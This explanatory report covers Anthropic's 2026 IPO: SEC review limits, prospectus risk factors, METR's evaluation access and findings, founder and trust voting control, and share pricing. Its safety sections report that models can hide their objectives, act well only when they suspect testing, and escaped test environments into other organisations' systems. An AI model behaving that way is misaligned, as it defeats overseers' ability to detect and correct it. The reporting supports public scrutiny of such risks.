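The SEC would have needed to find something important that was false or missing in Anthropic's filing to refuse or suspend it. Most of Scherer's points would not have shown this, because he took them from the filing itself, including the spending commitments, which were in its footnotes. Accounting rules generally keep payments for future services off the balance sheet, and a company that follows those rules and explains the payments has not hidden them.

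The objection would have been stronger a week earlier, when the total was still blank, because a buyer can hardly judge a company without knowing roughly how much it has promised to spend. But a first public filing often has gaps, and Anthropic filled this one on the day Scherer's article appeared, so the figure was in the prospectus before anyone could buy the shares.

He was also right that nobody had audited the 2026 accounts, but the rules require an audit only for full years. That may be a bad rule for a company that has changed as much as Anthropic did in 2026. The SEC could change the rule for future IPOs, but it could not treat Anthropic's filing as incomplete for following it.

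His doubts about demand, competition and costs are forecasts that may turn out to be right, and investors should consider them. But expecting a business to fail does not make its prospectus false. A regulator that blocked a share sale for that reason would be judging whether the shares were a good investment, as Massachusetts did with Apple.

Warren's question about revenue from investors and suppliers fits the legal test better than any of Scherer's arguments about the commitments. If a large part of Anthropic's growth had come from companies that it was paying or that were funding it, and the prospectus had obscured this, the SEC would have had grounds for a stop order. Scherer's complaint about circular deals in the AI industry touched on the same problem. But someone would have had to show that Anthropic had concealed such revenue, and the customer figures suggest there was too little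 of it to make a significant difference.

The safety objections face a similar limit, because the SEC cannot refuse a listing on the grounds that a product is dangerous. Makers of cigarettes and weapons have long sold shares to the public. The SEC can require a company to describe the danger. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic did so at length, and also warned that shareholders might find it hard to replace its directors.

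If Anthropic had known of a serious loss of control that was likely to lead to lawsuits or government restrictions, leaving it out could have made the prospectus misleading. The reports that Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin requested might have revealed such an incident and given the SEC a reason to act, although their letter did not mention the SEC's powers, as far as the press accounts show.

Direct Message News objects that the prospectus warns potential investors about dangers that would affect everyone. People can avoid the financial risk by not buying shares, but that would not protect them from an AI catastrophe. US securities law gives people outside the sale no say in whether the company should build the technology.

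## Whether Anthropic had answered the safety concerns

The SEC could not refuse a listing on the grounds that a product was dangerous, so Anthropic itself decided whether it had done enough about the risks it had described. Levine thought it had not done enough. By the first day of trading, Anthropic had described those risks at great length and let outside evaluators examine some of them. The evaluators agreed that the danger from its models was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and found the company's own evidence weak.

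### Safety risks in the prospectus

In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned of existential risks to humanity and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) picks out the most striking warnings, several of which are about whether Anthropic would notice a problem in time.

Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that research or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It had mentioned in the September draft that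 models sometimes know they are being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A model could therefore pass a test by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested.

A company can usually fix a known fault and show that it has done so. Anthropic was telling investors that showing this might become more difficult as its models improved, which made Levine's request harder to meet. A pause of a few months would have helped only if safety research had advanced faster than the models during that time.

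*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a similar warning from Anthropic that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company also doubts that it could insure itself against the worst outcomes, since even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

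The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But length is a poor measure of danger. The quantum computing company Quantinuum came second with 50,400 words, and hardly anyone considers quantum computers a threat to civilization.

### The legal purpose of a risk factor

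The law requires a company to disclose risk factors to buyers, but the disclosure also protects the company, its directors and its underwriters. Buyers who lose money find it much harder to win a lawsuit against them over a danger that the prospectus clearly described.

A company also has to be honest about what has already gone wrong. In 2023 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because the company had described misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it had already happened. Anthropic had disclosed several cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found one of these cases only while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models.

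Disclosing a risk does not by itself reduce it. If a chemical company warns investors that one of its tanks may leak, the tank is still just as likely to leak. Investors may pay less for the shares, which gives the owners a reason to repair the tank, but only if the repair costs less than the fall in the company's value.

This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment. For example, a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out a $2 trillion company and do $50 trillion of harm to everyone else would cost shareholders $20 billion on average and other people $500 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money would reject a $30 billion safeguard that removed this risk. Anthropic's directors may take the other $500 billion into account, because they run a public benefit corporation, but the share price would not reflect it.

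The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued before the filing that securities law assumes the worst outcome for an investor is a financial one. It predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in business terms such as liability and damage to its reputation. Anthropic used those terms in its prospectus, but it also stated the danger to humanity directly. Readers still have to trust the company for most of what the prospectus says. Anthropic states on the cover that no regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

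### The risk of political backlash

Anthropic also told investors that talking about these dangers could cost it money. In its prospectus, it warned that its positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said the government might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff.

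In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the military unrestricted lawful use of Claude, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

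Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Shareholders who come to think this costs too much may press the company to stop, but they will find it hard to argue that it hadn't told them.

### Contact with Levine

Levine said on 16 October that he had been in contact with Anthropic, 金融界 reported. Neither side seems to have announced an agreement. Levine warned again on 2 November, and the offering went ahead on 19 November, so the talks evidently did not produce the pause he wanted.

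Anthropic's most substantial step on safety that week was to announce on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Levine's letter became public the same day, but Amodei had promised the access in September. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was acting on some of its concerns before Levine wrote, and it gives no reason to think that his letter changed the company's plans.

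### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

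METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information before publication if it falls into narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

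Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but METR has less power than a bank regulator. A regulator can fine a bank or order it to change, and the bank cannot remove the examiners. METR's employees are at Anthropic by invitation, and METR can criticize the company but cannot force it to act.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this objection in September and added that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. One of Anthropic's conditions for evaluators is that they hold no shares in the company.

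According to City AM, the Financial Times reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. The case suggests that government testing depends heavily on Anthropic's willingness to give access, which would have mattered less if the institute had a legal right to inspect models.

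### What METR found

In August Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models up to July, including Claude Mythos 5. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The rating in its previous report was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic justifies the "low" rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Even if a model were misaligned, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

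METR published its assessment on 20 October, six days after the investor day. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

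METR's low rating relied on the limits of the models' capabilities rather than on safeguards. Anthropic was selling shares partly to pay for more capable models, so it was working to remove those limits. The assessment of July's models is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the models that the IPO will fund.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had staff-level access. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

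METR looked more deeply at a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research more than people can manage. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions on this subject, partly because the company relied on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

On 5 November, two weeks before trading began, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the report's August version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

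METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day. Anthropic shared extensive private data for the assessment and left METR free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

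| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research assessment, 5 November | Terms announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could use | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The internal report and extensive private data | Internal tools, offices and conversations with staff |
| Could Anthropic veto it? | Yes | METR could freely share its main conclusions | No |
| What Anthropic could redact | Any part | Any non-public information | Narrow categories agreed in advance |
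| What Anthropic did redact | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence | – |

Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was wider than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because it and METR had agreed the terms of this assessment separately. Its reason for the redactions is sensible. If a rival could learn from METR how to speed up its research, an assessment meant to make AI safer would accelerate the race to develop it. But the redactions prevent investors and officials from examining the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR.

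METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a published review that Anthropic could have blocked, which is the best answer to the charge that METR is too close to the company. SE Gyges's point about authority is harder to dismiss, since nothing METR published obliged Anthropic to change its IPO plans.

Levine wanted Anthropic to respond transparently and to resolve the risks. The company published a good deal of unflattering information, including a rating that had got worse, but it had not resolved the risks, and it told investors much the same in its prospectus. City AM reported in September that Anthropic claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but the safeguards could still be too weak for what the industry is building.

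### Amodei's proposals to slow AI development

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that AI companies also had to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm "has time to keep up". One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. He wanted each leading company to admit outside evaluators, such as those from METR, and said that Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others.

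In November, the month of the listing, he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing laws that would require leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

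This is close to the government review that Anthropic's executives and others reportedly objected to in the spring. Either Amodei's position had changed a lot in six months, or the company had objected to something more specific in that draft.

Amodei can want both a slowdown and a listing without contradicting himself, because he is asking for rules that bind every developer. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days and lost one quarter's growth of 20%, its revenue in the next quarter would stay at the third-quarter level of $17.0 billion instead of rising to $20.4 billion, and some customers might move to a rival for good. Customers would have less reason to leave if every leading developer had to wait. But Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount on the same dates, so even a shared delay would be expensive for its new shareholders.

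Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, so the company sold its shares without knowing whether such rules would ever be adopted. If they aren't, it will have to choose between slowing down alone and keeping up with rivals.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei setting the terms. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can worsen the risks, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, was preparing an IPO, and boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep its competitors behind it. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to examine the plan's details carefully and consult people with nothing to gain from it, but this conflict of interest does not make outside testing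 or a waiting period a bad idea.

### Whether a listing makes Anthropic less careful

People worried about the listing think public shareholders will push Anthropic to grow faster than is safe. Much of their evidence comes from the company itself. Amodei acknowledged in September that competition for profit can make AI more dangerous, and Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks named commercial pressure as a reason developers keep going. The Straits Times reports that in the draft prospectus Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending uncertain and stressed that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. An investor could conclude from those two statements that it would be easier to cut spending on safety than on new models.

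But most of this pressure existed before the IPO. Anthropic had already signed contracts worth about $900 billion, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Staying private would not have cancelled them. A listing adds to the pressure because the share price reacts within minutes when a model is late, and employees can watch their wealth fall with it. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, because by early December the shares had traded for only about two weeks.

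Anthropic's supporters compare the present with a world in which the company does not exist or has fallen behind. Amodei argued in November that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so how they build it matters enormously when many developers can build powerful systems. If Anthropic dropped out, its customers would probably move to other developers, some of them less careful. A company with plenty of money can also afford to hold back a dangerous model for longer than one about to run out.

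Anthropic's conduct gives this view some support. It gave up federal business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and it disclosed embarrassing incidents shortly before trying to sell shares. Karpf's report that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals is slight evidence that rivals may follow its example. But praising a proposal takes little effort, and a rival giving evaluators the same access would be much better evidence of a race to the top.

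METR's October review weakens the supporters' case somewhat. If the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, Anthropic's extra care had not yet made its own models much less dangerous. Anthropic's success may also have pushed rivals to move faster. Its care could matter far more once models are capable of serious harm, but by then it would need better safeguards than those METR reviewed.

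The argument that Anthropic should be well funded gives weaker support for listing in November, because the realistic alternative to the IPO was a private Anthropic with about $131 billion. Supporters of the listing have to show that a public Anthropic will be safer than a private one with that much money. Their best argument is that the large bills come due after 2027, and raising money early will reduce the pressure on the company then.

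On balance, the critics have better evidence about incentives and the supporters have better evidence about Anthropic's behaviour, though all of that behaviour dates from before the company had public shareholders. A harder test will come if Anthropic has to delay a profitable model while its rivals release theirs. Shareholders who objected to the delay could sell, but they could not easily overrule the founders, who hold just over half of the votes on most matters.

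## Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Public shareholders cannot take control of Anthropic. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on nearly everything else. Anthropic says this arrangement keeps investors from pushing it away from its mission. Levine and other pension officials object when shareholders have no way to correct the people in charge.

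### Five classes of share

In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the company's share classes. The public can buy only Class A shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
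| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Other shareholders, including the founders, have no vote on those four. The trust had promised to elect a majority of the board by September 2027 and did so in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor, agrees only with qualifications that the trust really elects a majority.

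Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them is best known for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

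The founders' extra votes are much newer than the trust. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the company was preparing to introduce them to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

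The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

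The founders' control ends once their company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. At least five would have to leave, which could take decades. Even then, shareholders would not control the board, because the trust's power to elect a majority has no end date. Shareholders would gain the deciding vote on the other three seats, but only gradually. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election each year.

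### A vote that every public shareholder opposes

Suppose Anthropic asks shareholders to approve a plan to issue many new shares to its staff. The founders support it and all other Class A shareholders vote against it. For simplicity, assume there are 10 billion Class A shares and the founders own 1.7 billion of them.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' Class F share | 50.1% | – |
| The founders' Class A shares | 8.5% | – |
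| All other Class A shares | – | 41.4% |
| **Total** | **58.6%** | **41.4%** |

The plan passes easily, and it would still pass by 50.1% to 49.9% if the founders had already given away all their Class A shares. Selling more shares to the public would not help the opponents either, because all Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. The prospectus states that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

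The one exception is when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among the public's Class A shares, and the plan in the example would fail. This can happen only if a founder abstains or has left, or if there are more than two options, because when all seven founders vote yes or no, at least four always agree.

Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on some changes that would harm that class's rights. Class A holders cannot use this vote to replace a director or change the company's strategy.

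### Who can change the trust's powers

Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees presumably take part through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. Public shareholders cannot change it against the founders' wishes.

This helps explain why Anthropic wanted a founders' share. The trust already prevented shareholders from electing most of the board. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule had still applied after the IPO and the founders had held only a tenth of the votes, new investors might eventually have gathered enough votes to weaken the trust, which Class F makes much harder.

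The trust has less protection from the founders. The four directors it chose have a majority on the board, so they could dismiss Dario Amodei if, for example, he released a dangerous model. But if most of the staff sided with Amodei, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the case provides little evidence about whether the board was right. But it shows how weak a board can be when staff and investors both oppose it. Anthropic has removed most of its investors' power to put this kind of pressure on the board but has given its employees a formal role.

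The founders also took part in choosing the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees' independence is hard to judge until they oppose the founders on something important.

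Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's special share. If someone who does not share the company's mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company, Delaware law requires those suing to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A large pension fund could easily meet this requirement. Winning would be harder, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision.

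### Levine's warning in November

On 2 November, a week after the prospectus made the voting terms public, Levine repeated his October request that Anthropic pause its IPO, according to Al Bayan. Its headline says that he warned of weaker shareholder rights, but the only argument about shareholders in the article is that New York's pension funds may become long-term investors, which makes protecting shareholders and being open about risks essential.

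Al Bayan lists no voting term that he wanted Anthropic to remove and no replacement he wanted, which makes his warning hard to act on. Anthropic could have limited the founders' control to ten years, for example, or dropped Class F and kept the trust. Either change would have strengthened shareholders' rights, but the two would have had very different effects on who runs the company.

The main voting terms seem to have stayed the same until the listing. On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker gave the founders' share as 50.1% and the trust's as four of seven directors, though he cited the October prospectus. Investors sometimes get such terms changed. In June the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask state officials to relax the agreement that protects its mission if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic evidently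 found enough buyers without giving up founder control.

Like Levine, SOC Investment Group spoke for pension investors. The group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged caution about the IPO on 10 November. It had earlier asked Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, to postpone the offering.

### How SpaceX compares

Levine had been much more specific about SpaceX. On 14 May 2026 he, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, the head of California's public employees' pension fund, published a joint letter about the company's reported plans. According to the New York City Comptroller, they asked for four changes:

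- one vote per share, or a date on which the extra votes would expire
- a board with a majority of independent directors, and different people as chair and chief executive
- no clause forcing shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration instead of court
- review by an independent committee of deals between SpaceX and Elon Musk's other companies

They also objected to several features that would make Musk hard to remove or sue. Because of the trust and Delaware law, only some of these objections apply to Anthropic.

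| Objection to SpaceX | Position at Anthropic | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes for Musk that never expire | Extra votes for seven founders, with no fixed end date | Mostly |
| Musk can in effect veto his own dismissal | Directors elected by the trust can outvote the founders on the board | Mostly not |
| "Controlled company" status, which relaxes some exchange rules | Anthropic has the same status | Yes |
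| Musk is chief executive, technology chief and chair | Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister chairs the board | Partly |
| Forced arbitration and Texas limits on lawsuits | Anthropic is a Delaware company | No |
| Deals with Musk's other companies | Anthropic's biggest deals are with Google and Amazon, which the founders do not control | Mostly not |

The objection to extra votes is the strongest one against Anthropic. Seven people are less likely than one to act on a whim, and their control can end, while Musk's extra votes were to be perpetual. But pension officials wanted a set date for the extra votes to end. Without one, a founder who loses investors' confidence in 2030 may still share control of the company in 2045.

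Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but controlled companies are exempt. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The trust still chooses its own four directors, so her role should matter most in choosing the other three.

Anthropic does much better on shareholders' access to the courts. In June Kyle Seeley, who leads shareholder engagement for the New York State pension fund, said that avoiding Texas would address many concerns about the next AI listings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic stayed in Delaware, where state law protects that access, so shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sue if the founders break the law.

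The pension officials asked for an independent board because they wanted directors who would protect shareholders. Anthropic's trust goes further than they asked on independence, since it chooses a majority of directors without needing the founders' votes. But the trustees' job is different from protecting shareholders, and they may think they should approve a decision that costs shareholders a great deal of money.

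### Would stronger shareholders make Anthropic safer?

Anthropic argues that investors might push it to put profit ahead of humanity's interests. In the prospectus, it calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". KSL adds that the staggered board would make a hostile takeover harder once the founders' votes lapse, which matters to a company that worries about its AI falling into the wrong hands. Anthropic also told investors that it might slow or stop development if the risks exceeded the available safeguards, Al Bayan reports. Doing so would be easier if angry shareholders could not replace the management.

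The pension funds can reply that founders make mistakes too, and that someone needs the power to correct them. When Levine announced the SpaceX letter, he called sound governance "fundamental to a company's long-term success". Investors who dislike Anthropic's terms can usually refuse to buy the shares, but a pension fund that tracks an index may end up holding them anyway. In June, shortly before SpaceX began trading, Levine said that excluding a single company would be unprecedented for the city's funds. He planned to press SpaceX for better governance as a shareholder instead, though shareholders have little leverage when the founders can win every vote.

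The financial evidence does not clearly favour the pension funds. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because investors may accept worse terms from companies they expect to do well. Three years is also a short time for a pension fund, whose main worry is a founder who stays in control too long.

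Some critics want both more safety and more shareholder power, but these goals may conflict. Shareholders who could overrule the founders might demand more caution after a serious incident and less when a rival released a better model. Levine's two requests therefore support each other only if he expects most shareholders to be at least as cautious as the founders.

Pension funds have some reason to do this, because they own shares in thousands of companies that an AI accident could harm. Suppose a fund has $80 billion in US shares, including $1.1 billion in Anthropic. Suppose also that a safeguard would cut Anthropic's value by 5% but prevent a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out the company and reduce the value of all other US shares by 10%.

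| | Cost of the safeguard | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The pension fund | $55 million | $90 million |
| An investor with $1.1 billion in Anthropic and no other shares | $55 million | $11 million |

The pension fund should vote for the safeguard, and the other investor should vote against it. Judging by their shareholdings, the founders also have most of their money in Anthropic. At a $2 trillion valuation, each founder's stake would be worth about $28 billion, or nearly $6 billion after the promised donations. Class F protects the founders from other people's financial pressure, but not from the financial pressure created by their own stakes.

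But pension funds would vote alongside hedge funds, early backers and employees, many of whom would have a far larger share of their wealth in Anthropic. Even fund managers who own the whole market often judge each company separately, by what is best for its own share price. Most of the pressure from investors in October was about growth and costs, so it is hard to believe that shareholders with more power would have slowed the company down.

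On safety grounds, Anthropic has a good case for limiting shareholders' power, but a weaker one for giving so much of that power to the founders with no end date. An expiry date for Class F, with strong protection for the trust, would meet one of the main requests in the SpaceX letter without letting investors elect most of the board. The founders would have to persuade shareholders to renew their control, and the trust could still resist pressure to take more risks.

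A more direct safeguard would be a clear rule about who can stop a release. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) thinks the prospectus shows who has this power and urges investors to test whether that power would survive a missed revenue target. Frazier is less sure, and told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

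OpenAI's equivalent committee has explicit power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The power comes from an agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI cannot treat it as just an internal policy. Altman still makes the ordinary release decisions, and nobody knows whether the committee would overrule him if a lot of money were at stake. Anthropic could give its own committee the same power without giving public shareholders any more votes.

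## How the offering's price and timing changed in November

Anthropic kept its timetable and its founders' control, but it did not get the $2 trillion valuation its backers had expected. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including unissued shares, or about $1.1 trillion without them. Two weeks earlier, some investors had wanted a much lower price or a postponement.

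### The market fall of 5 November

In late October investors were still discussing a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Tangermann reports that many of the winners had campaigned against data centres, which was bad news for Anthropic because it needs a great deal of new computing capacity. On 5 November a selloff in technology shares wiped $2.5 trillion off the value of the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*.

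According to Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, three prospective investors thought Anthropic's valuation should come down, and one of them suggested about $1 trillion. The report also cited an investor who doubted that institutions would put more money into AI companies after such losses and suggested postponing the offering. Another wanted Anthropic to raise about $80 billion instead of up to $100 billion.

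A fund that asks for a lower price may be bargaining. The suggestion to postpone is slightly stronger evidence of real doubt, because investors can't buy cheap shares if the offering doesn't go ahead. OpenAI was also having trouble raising money. It had secured about $11 billion of the $30 billion it first sought from private investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had wanted.

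Bloomberg then reported that investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

### Two valuations from one price range

On 10 November Anthropic launched its road show and offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. By midday, the valuations in headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (*How to Read an AI Headline*, 2026). Fox Business reported $1.02 trillion (Sorace, *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, 2026), and Fortune reported $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion (Forlini, *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation*, 2026).

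These figures are all correct, but they are based on different share counts. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale, worth $1.02 trillion at $78 each. Fortune's figures also include shares that Anthropic will probably issue later, which brings the count to about 18 billion.

The final prospectus, filed on 19 November, gives slightly higher share counts because Anthropic had enlarged the sale. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts them at 13.22 billion shares outstanding and 18.14 billion fully diluted. The table applies both counts to the prices at which the shares sold and traded.

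| Share price | Valuation on outstanding shares | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the offering price | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| About $97, the first day's close | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $111.50, the first trade | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |

Anthropic listed far below $1.5 trillion based on its outstanding shares, and it was still below that value at its first trade. It listed just above $1.5 trillion based on its fully diluted share count. A third count leaves out 847 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund because a subsidiary of the company holds them. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.03 trillion on that count.

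The fully diluted count is the better guide for someone buying a share. About 1.55 billion of the 4.9 billion extra shares would go to Amazon, which can swap its notes for them at around $3.37 each. A limit on Amazon's ownership delays part of the swap, but Amazon has a strong reason to complete it, because the shares are worth $83 each and repayment of the notes would bring in far less. Most of the rest come from options and share awards for staff. A share that is now one part in 13.2 billion will be closer to one part in 18 billion in a few years, or a smaller fraction if Anthropic keeps issuing new shares.

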